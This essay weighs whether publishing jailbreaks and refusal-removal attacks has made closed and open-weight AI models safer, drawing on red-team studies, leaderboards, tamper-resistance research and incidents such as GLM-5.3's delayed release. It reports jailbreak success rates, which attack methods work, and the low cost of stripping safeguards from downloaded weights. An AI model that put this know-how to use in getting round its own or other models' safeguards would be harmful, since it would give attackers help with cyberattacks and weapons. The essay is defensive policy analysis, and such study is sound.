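A host can respond to a new jailbreak much as Anthropic did, by changing its filter for all its customers. This stops the first kind of attacker, as long as they stay with that host. In the example with strong safeguards, suppose half the attempts go through hosts that fix the problem on day 14, and none of those attackers move elsewhere. The new tool then adds 72,010 successes instead of 138,700.

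The size of the largest models makes hosts more important, because many people who would like to misuse such a model will find it easier to rent access than to run it themselves. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that the full version of that model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes. Even the most heavily compressed version needs 217 gigabytes, and its quality is clearly worse. A computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed version.

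People without expensive hardware may not have to rent access to a model from an honest company, though. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a black market in access to open-weight models, similar to the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. A host that sells to criminals has no reason to add a filter, so its customers could use a model almost as freely as someone who holds the weights.

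None of this affects attackers who run their own copy of the model. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that laws requiring developers to prevent modification of published weights are technically infeasible to comply with. The paper also argues that the duty to watermark output (add a hidden mark identifying it as machine-generated) belongs with whoever builds an application on the model. That would put the duty on someone who can still change the system.

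**Safer successor models.** A developer can train the next version to resist the attack. Hosts that switch to it protect their services against the first kind of attacker, and ordinary users get a model less likely to accidentally help with something harmful. Attackers who hold the old weights can keep using them until they need the new version's abilities.

When attackers do need a newer model, it must be much better protected than its predecessor just to keep the risk the same, because it is usually more capable. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. If the safeguards on both models are equally easy to remove, the newer one gives attackers more capability. A successor reduces the danger from people who hold the weights only if its protection improves faster than its abilities, or if the developer leaves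 out the dangerous abilities.

**Removal from hosting sites.** 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had begun hosting it almost as soon as it came out. Novita AI, another commercial host, has also offered it to developers under Microsoft's name.

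Microsoft removed its model about as fast as any developer could, and its reason was unrelated to any published attack. When an attack prompts the removal, the model has usually been public for weeks or months, so there are more copies to find. Casper and colleagues point out that removal can still make a model much harder to obtain. This may deter casual users who have not downloaded it yet, as may the removal of altered versions by a site such as Hugging Face. Neither step affects anyone who already has the file. Removal stops attackers who rely on hosts only if the hosts withdraw the model too, and nothing obliged OctoAI or Novita AI to do so.

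The licence for published weights can impose duties on companies that use them. According to KIberblick, the licence for GLM-5.3 lets anyone use, change, retrain, share and sell the model, with one main exception. If a company's group takes in more than $10 billion over twelve months, the company must pass a safety review by Z.ai before offering the model as a service to others. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

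The clause could lead the biggest cloud companies to filter requests, which would stop some attackers of the first kind, but its reach is small. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it exempts products that build the model into particular features, as well as services that only pass requests on to someone else's copy. For everyone except the largest cloud companies, the licence works like the very permissive MIT licence. Smaller hosts, including any that cater to criminals, need no review. The clause also doesn't stop people who hold the weights from removing the refusals, since the licence allows them to modify the model. A stricter licence could forbid this, and a law-abiding business might comply, but someone planning fraud or a break-in is already prepared to break more serious rules.

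Only changes to the weights themselves can hinder both kinds of attacker, and developers can be sure that every copy includes those changes only if they make them before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try experimental methods for making safeguards resist tampering. Casper and colleagues still expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome.

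Leaving material out of the training data works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also one that found a version of it ineffective for gpt-oss. They regard hacking as an open problem because the skills that help attackers are closely tied to those that help defenders.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make a model worse at hacking before publishing its weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so attackers who hold the weights still gained a much better tool, though a less capable one than Moonshot could have released.

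A developer can also test before release what a copy of the model could do with its refusals removed. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do this. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that the company trained the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. OpenAI then published the weights, and hundreds of versions without refusals followed. The test could not prevent these versions, but it let OpenAI decide about the release on the assumption that they would appear.

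Özcan and colleagues object that the standard shifts with each release, because companies compare a new model with those already available. Each company also makes the comparison by its own rules, without outside oversight. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues propose shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, including, in some cases, releasing weights only to verified users. That restriction would keep some attackers from getting the weights, but only as long as no verified user leaked them.

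### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for about two weeks. The company had made the model by training GLM-5.2's base further, including on finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai wanted the model to be better at discovering flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than intended. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai said it would publish the weights after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.ai, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

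For those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed service. Subscribers to Z.ai's programming plan could use it on the company's systems, but only verified users could use the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added programs to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The stated aim was to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defense, according to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026).

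Z.ai also used its GLM models to find flaws in other people's software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company opened a site for disclosing flaws on the day of the announcement. Z.ai said the models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of which it rated high or critical, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Maintainers of open-source programs could ask for a scan of their code. This work can also hinder attackers who have the weights, even if they remove the model's refusals, because they cannot exploit a repaired flaw on an updated system.

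Anthropic had used a restricted release in the same way, but gave defenders more time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic never published the Mythos weights, so the head start lasted until another developer caught up, whereas Z.ai had set a deadline for the head start it gave defenders.

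The company first published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, and then those of the full model on August 28. Of the protections added in the two weeks, only the trained refusals were released with the weights. When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

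KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not tell what the two-week delay had achieved. To measure the difference, they would have needed Z.ai to show how the model behaved before and after the extra work, including with its refusals removed. Later test results suggest that the delay did little to strengthen the refusals. The repairs to other software may have helped more, but the number of flaws found does not show how many the maintainers fixed before August 28.

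Even so, such a delay is the closest an open-weight model comes to having a patch window, the time that coordinated disclosure allows for private repair. A software maker can send the fix to existing users when that time ends, but an open-weight developer has to finish it before release, while one change still reaches every future user, including those who intend to misuse the model.

Delaying a model's release is only partly like the patch window in software. A patch window opens each time someone finds a flaw, and a software company can have as many as it needs. The delay before release happens once, and the developer can test the model only against attacks that exist by then. A public tool for removing safeguards is therefore useful to the developer if it comes out before the weights, but one published a day after them can help only with the next model.

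Two weeks is also too short for the most durable safeguard, which is leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training data. A developer can retrain refusals or adjust a filter in that time, but changing the original data may mean training the model again from the beginning. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may not discover that their data filtering has failed until the end of a long training run. GLM-5.3 shares its base with GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, so when the delay began, Z.ai could no longer withhold anything the base had learned before that release.

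## Whether public attacks have made closed services safer

If publishing attacks strengthens defenses anywhere, the effect should appear first in closed services, because their developers can respond to each new attack. Some of these services have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024. It is less clear that public attacks caused this, because the same companies were also paying testers, working with governments and adding staff.

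### How much harder jailbreaking has become

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert searched each one for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer questions about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system, because it still had a publicly known weakness. It took more than seven hours on the newer system, and the expert had to develop a new attack. AISI says the newer system took about 40 times as much effort.

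That figure comes from tests of two unnamed systems on one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and progress was uneven. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Models that resisted jailbreaks on biology were often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. The 10-minute result counts against publication because the weakness was already public and the developer had not fixed it. At that point, publication was helping attackers more than defenders.

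Anthropic has published results for several generations of its filters, which are technically called classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%, though the evidence for its strength came from artificially generated attacks.

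Later, Anthropic replaced the separate filters for requests and answers with one that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Red-teamers' successful attempts fell by more than half. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 the company's defenses had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. Narrower jailbreaks still got through. The 1,700 hours can't be compared with AISI's seven, because they are the total for a campaign that never fully succeeded, while AISI's figure is the time one successful attack took.

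Results since then have been mixed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS reports that in April AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than six hours, no longer than it had spent on the stronger of the two systems it had tested earlier.

Closed services have improved more against simple attacks than against sophisticated ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the AI Security Lab at AI4I, an Italian research institute, tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with its own open-source attack toolkit. The lab tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI models checked every apparent success. The lab's summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that both models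 resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, but attacks that adjust to the model's replies sometimes did.

Some other companies' models are much weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The finding comes from *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by FAR.AI. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers.

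For that study, FAR.AI gathered 67 techniques, most adapted from papers, public code and online forums. It tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of these areas.

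| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

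The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The success counts are probably too low, because the automated grader missed nearly a quarter of the successes that human graders found in a sample.

The scores of zero also have to be read with caution, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to their target. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, a few months after AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it, though OpenAI may have changed the safeguards in between. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another universal jailbreak, which made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. A zero therefore means only that a service resists common public techniques, but that is still an improvement over a service that an expert could break in 10 minutes with a known technique. The improvement reduces misuse less while attackers can take their requests to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

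### From a known attack to a filter

Developers can use a known jailbreak to build a defense. They collect one or more examples, and a language model writes many variations that keep the style of the attack but ask for other harmful things. The developers then train a filter to tell these variations apart from harmless requests, and they adjust its threshold so that it doesn't just refuse more of everything. If the training works, the filter also blocks related attacks it has never seen.

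*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a filter can learn to block published attacks. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, tested six published attack strategies on three language models, each protected by a filter that checks requests. They took one successful example of each strategy, generated 1,000 variations, and used these to retrain the filters. The success rate of the same strategies then fell by 99.6% on average, and the success rate of altered versions that the filters had not seen fell by 93.6%.

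For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before the retraining, about 4 familiar ones and 64 altered ones would still succeed afterwards. Much of the improvement came from the machine-written variations. The average attack success rate was about 1.3% with them and 12% without them. Peng and colleagues also tried having a model write text-matching rules, which takes fewer resources. The rules worked well against familiar attacks but much worse against altered ones.

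Real attackers may do better than these figures suggest. The team designed the altered versions in advance, and somebody who had studied the retrained filter might find a way around it. The rate of mistaken refusals is low partly because the test drew its harmless requests from the same collection as the training. The method also works only if the company notices the jailbreak and has time to respond before anyone does serious harm. That is a reasonable assumption if attackers need a model's help over many sessions, but not if a single answer is enough.

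The study is good evidence that published attacks are useful to defenders. Peng and colleagues generated their attacks with a public toolkit and took the harmful requests from a list that Zou and colleagues had released with their 2023 attack. Without these, the team would have had to build its own. But the results also weaken the case for publishing each new attack. If one example is enough to train a filter, the developer can get that example from a private report or its own records.

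Companies seem to respond to attacks that circulate in public. FAR.AI rewrote the techniques it collected because it expected providers to have blocked the exact prompts. New combinations of the same ideas still worked against Grok and Gemini, so blocking a prompt does not necessarily stop the technique behind it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's later filters, reports that bugs in the surrounding software, and not only prompts, could act as jailbreaks. A library of public attacks would be unlikely to reveal such bugs. The paper also warns that a developer who relies on artificial tests alone may build a filter that overfits to them, and it recommends regular human red-teaming.

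### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to do something similar on a live service in June 2026, after Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards and the US government restricted access to the model. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, AISI, the US government and private organizations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, though CNAS notes that AISI developed some form of jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

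Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Officials said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the first time anyone had used them to restrict an AI model. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details and argued that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. Anthropic later found in tests that weaker models could identify the same software flaws and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit.

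Whoever was right about the danger, Anthropic was able to withdraw the model on the day the order arrived, although it said hundreds of millions of people had access to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30. When Anthropic loosened the biology filter on August 7, about 85% fewer biology questions were diverted to a weaker model in its tests. Each change reached every user at once, so customers who had done nothing wrong also lost the model for more than two weeks.

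Anthropic then opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unusually open. Anyone can submit without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish the finding at a time agreed with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. The program does not pay, unlike Anthropic's bounty program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, whose participants may not discuss their findings without permission, even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in openness to outside pressure after the suspension, since the risks covered by the bounty program are no smaller.

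Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners worked with Anthropic on its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
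- how easily an attacker can obtain it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it stays at level 0 however easy it is to find and use. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before other tools could find it would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Publication therefore raises the rating only of jailbreaks that add something to existing tools. CNAS proposes a similar assessment and also distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt that people can copy.

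### What caused the improvement

All four companies whose models FAR.AI tested had access to public attacks, but only two had largely closed off the common techniques by July 2026, so publication alone cannot explain the improvement. FAR.AI credits more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. AISI also concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money companies put into them. It found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so companies could not have relied on more capable models to solve the problem.

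A company can also improve one area and neglect others. Expert combinations produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model did no better or got worse, although the same public techniques were available for all five.

Much of the documented work on securing closed services happened in private, with developers learning from attacks that no one had yet published. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes how AISI's red team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, to find and report attacks and help fix the weaknesses they exposed. Anthropic also offered bounties for universal jailbreaks of filters it had not yet deployed, so that it could fix weaknesses before attackers could use them. The Fable filter came from Amazon's report, which was not a public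 attack.

Spending on monitoring is harder to separate from publication. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which would help against attacks from any source. But in a 2025 report on its safeguards, the company says it also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. A public post can therefore alert a company to an attack it would otherwise have missed, though it also alerts attackers.

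Publication probably helps most by training the people who do the private work. FAR.AI's red-teamer combined techniques drawn largely from public sources, and Peng and colleagues could test their defense because other researchers had described and packaged attacks. This supports publishing methods and results. The case for releasing a working attack on a current service before the developer can respond is weaker, because a private report would teach the developer the same thing.

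Private reporting only works if somebody reads the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws, while OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for them. Of the four companies FAR.AI tested, only the two with a formal route for jailbreak reports had models that held up. Four companies are too few to establish a cause, and a company that cares about safeguards is likely to invest in both reporting routes and stronger defenses. But when a company ignores private reports, a researcher may see publication as the only way to force a fix.

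Public pressure can work even when the attack is not published. The suspension of Fable 5 made the dispute over its safeguards international news, and the open reporting program followed within weeks, while the technique itself went to the company and the government. FAR.AI's leaderboard applies similar pressure by naming the weak models and giving the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI sent the details only to the companies, but governments and established researchers can request access. It is too early to say whether Google or SpaceXAI will respond.

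Outsiders can easily give publication too much credit because they see published attacks and improved safeguards but not the private reports in between. OpenAI's bounty agreement, like Anthropic's, covers all findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how long each company takes to fix the jailbreaks it learns of. If those figures separated public attacks from private reports, they would show whether publication makes companies act faster.

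## Whether public attacks have made open-weight models safer

FAR.AI hoped that its safety-gap toolkit would do for open-weight models what a public attack called AutoAttack had done for image recognition. Nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a public attack can only help make later models harder to misuse. Researchers learn from the attack which defenses fail, and developers build better ones. Researchers have learned a great deal about language models this way, but there is much less evidence that the models people download have improved as a result.

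### The AutoAttack precedent

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Small changes to the picture can make it choose the wrong label. Researchers rate defenses against this by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to a fixed amount, ε. If the original picture is x and its correct label is c, the attacker wins by finding a picture z such that

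distance(x, z) ≤ ε and label(z) ≠ c.

Nobody can test every possible change z to a picture, so robust accuracy is measured as the share of pictures for which a particular attack found no change that makes the model misclassify them. A weak attack therefore makes a defense look strong.

By 2020, researchers had broken many of the defenses that others had proposed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed poor testing. The usual test attack needed adjusting by hand for each defense, and even teams that tried to follow published guidelines could get it wrong. Croce and Hein combined four attacks that needed no adjustment, three with access to the classifier's internals and one without, into AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack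 was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 classifiers it was more than 10% lower, and the tests showed that several defenses were broken.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, and other researchers largely adopted it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack that came to cover more than 120 models. They also invited outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular defenses, because designers might otherwise build defenses that withstand only AutoAttack.

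AutoAttack clearly improved how researchers measure defenses, but it is less clear how much it improved the defenses themselves. The most successful defense, adversarial training, trains a classifier on pictures that an attacker has already altered. It predates AutoAttack, and Croce and Hein described it in 2020 as one of the few approaches nobody had defeated. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it still produces the ten most robust models in each category of the ranking. Those models are 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than a typical undefended classifier, though the gap has shrunk over the years.

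Some researchers doubt that the ranking reflects real danger. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard setting allows such large changes that simple detectors catch nearly all the altered pictures. *Position* (2025) argues that even these "toy" problems remain largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that language models will probably be harder.

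AutoAttack's record with image classifiers is strong evidence that a shared public attack exposes bad defenses, but weaker evidence that good defenses will follow for open-weight language models. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, while somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. AutoAttack also changes only the picture, whereas a person who has downloaded a language model can change the model itself.

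### Defenses meant to survive retraining

Research on open-weight language models has gone through a similar cycle. The safeguards added by ordinary refusal training are easy to remove, so researchers looked for ways to train models with safeguards that resist tampering. In one approach, published by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024, the developer uses training to simulate attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the model to resist them. In another, called unlearning, the developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

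Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2026 and found a large difference between what the designers of these defenses claimed and what other teams could confirm. Designers often reported that a defense withstood retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other teams' tests, the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps of retraining, and leading methods of refusal training and unlearning repeatedly failed within dozens of steps.

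The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because some of those numbers count training steps and others count examples. A training step usually processes a batch of examples. If each batch held 16 examples, 300 steps would amount to 4,800 examples, which is within the range that designers claimed. But the outside teams did break methods built specifically to resist tampering, so the designers did overestimate their defenses.

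The reasons resemble those that Croce and Hein found for image classifiers. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues for several of them. Test results can depend heavily on the settings the attacker chooses for the retraining, and a defense that holds against one kind of tampering may fail against another. Designers had also prepared their models for only a narrow range of attacks. When a defense survived repeated retraining, the model tended to lose general knowledge and fluency, much as robust classifiers lose ordinary accuracy.

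Researchers have since tried to standardize the tests. FAR.AI's July 2025 toolkit included only two removal methods, and Casper and colleagues concluded that no framework yet covered the full range of tampering. In 2026, Waterloo and FAR.AI followed with TamperBench, which included a wider set of attacks and gave researchers a rough equivalent of AutoAttack for language models. Its attacks succeeded against all 21 models, which shows how little protection the models had.

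### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A safeguard added at the end of training has to suppress or erase something the model already knows, and Casper and colleagues report that such knowledge is hard to remove. Partly for this reason, some researchers turned to the original training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times what existing defenses added after training had withstood, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than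 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but that it also discarded many harmless documents. (O'Brien is the second author of their review, so its favorable view of filtering is not entirely independent.)

Filtering appears to work best when a developer can leave out most of a scientific field. According to the review, it has not produced durable protection when used to change a general tendency, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse, or to remove a narrow scientific topic. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so 10,000 steps is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

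An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer. This weakness matters more as models learn to search the web. Some unlearning methods stopped models from using such documents, but tampering undid the unlearning, so an attacker could tamper with the model first and then supply the documents. Casper and colleagues know of no defense against this combination.

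Even then, the filtered model may be less useful to an attacker than one that knows the subject. Human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and the same may be true of language models. Casper and colleagues found no direct test of this in large models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of filtering applied to a leading commercial model in a harder subject. The removal of cyberattack material that Constantin described lowered the model's hacking score from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made. Although the share of tasks it failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter to an attacker who needs every step of a long operation to succeed, the model still completed about four tasks in five.

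Those scores also don't measure how much retraining an attacker would need to restore the missing hacking skill, a question O'Brien and colleagues asked about biology. Hacking may take less retraining to restore than biology because it draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

### How well downloaded models resist jailbreaks

A model's trained refusals are harder to bypass when the attacker can only send messages, as a customer does with a company's chatbot. Developers can train a new model on public jailbreaks the same way whether or not they later publish its weights.

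In tests, open-weight models have shown some resistance to simple attacks and much less to persistent ones. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight such models for Cisco, a networking company that sells AI security products. They sent each model 1,024 single messages and also ran automated attacks that continued over several messages. The single messages succeeded 13% of the time on average, and the longer conversations 64%.

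| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |

Chang and colleagues think the developers' priorities explain much of the variation, since Meta and Mistral leave more of the protection to whoever deploys the model. That explanation is plausible but is based on reading the companies' technical reports. Gemma may also have done well partly because it is far smaller than the others and may follow a long, indirect conversation less well. An AI model judged the answers in these tests, and Chang and colleagues warn that it produced both false positives and false negatives.

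CAISI found stronger resistance to jailbreaks in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so the results reflect the model's trained refusals without any filters that a host might add. It made 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model to find the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with its most effective jailbreak. When it answered, the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

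This is some of the best evidence that an open-weight model can withstand published jailbreaks. It fits the theory that developers learn from those jailbreaks, but CAISI did not investigate how Z.ai had trained the model. The jailbreaks may instead have failed because they were old, or poorly suited to a model they were not written for.

The refusals also depended on whether the request sounded malicious. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits for no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI regards all these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it did not test a copy with the refusals removed.

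### What remains when somebody removes the refusals

FAR.AI measured that worse case on five of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues gave each model multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology to find out how much it knew. They then rewrote some of the most dangerous questions as open requests and recorded how often the model complied, before and after they removed its refusals. Multiplying the two results gives what they call effective dangerous capability:

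effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much the share of questions a model answers correctly rises when its refusals are removed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a small model can answer 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and both comply with 10% of requests before the refusals are removed and 90% after. The small model's share rises from 4% to 36%, a gap of 32 points, and the large model's from 8% to 72%, a gap of 64. Compliance rises equally in both, but the large model's gap is twice as big because it can answer twice as many questions. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap also grew with size in the Llama models.

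The measure is limited because a model can get some multiple-choice answers right by guessing, and factual knowledge of biology is far from enough to make a weapon. But it does show why refusals that don't improve protect less each year if models keep gaining knowledge.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before its release was more demanding. Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, rather than just removing its refusals. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful purposes before release.

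Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much an attacker can now gain by removing refusals. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported success rates of 64% to 100% across three techniques. They found that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Jeroen Vonk, a blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, separates the three techniques in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) and says Anthropic tried each variant 50 times.

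| What the attacker needs | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Result with safeguarded Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ability to send requests | 64% | Refused |
| Control over how the model is run | 92% | Not possible through Anthropic's interface |
| The weights | 100% | Not possible without the weights |

Only the first row compares the two companies' safeguards against an attack that both models could face. The other two rows show what an attacker gains from having the weights, and a Claude model might do no better if somebody published its weights. Still, the 64% in the first row is a poor result, because that attack requires no technical skill.

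Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. Vonk also notes that the company's analysis ends by asking governments to test the successors of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can help defenders too, and other evidence supports their main finding. CAISI had already seen GLM-5.2 build exploits without objecting when the purpose did not sound malicious, and altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

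Anthropic also removed the model's refusals itself, using about $4,400 worth of computing. It estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered one refused only 2% to 12% and performed no worse on science questions. By FAR.AI's measure, removing the refusals would increase the model's effective dangerous capability roughly ninefold or more.

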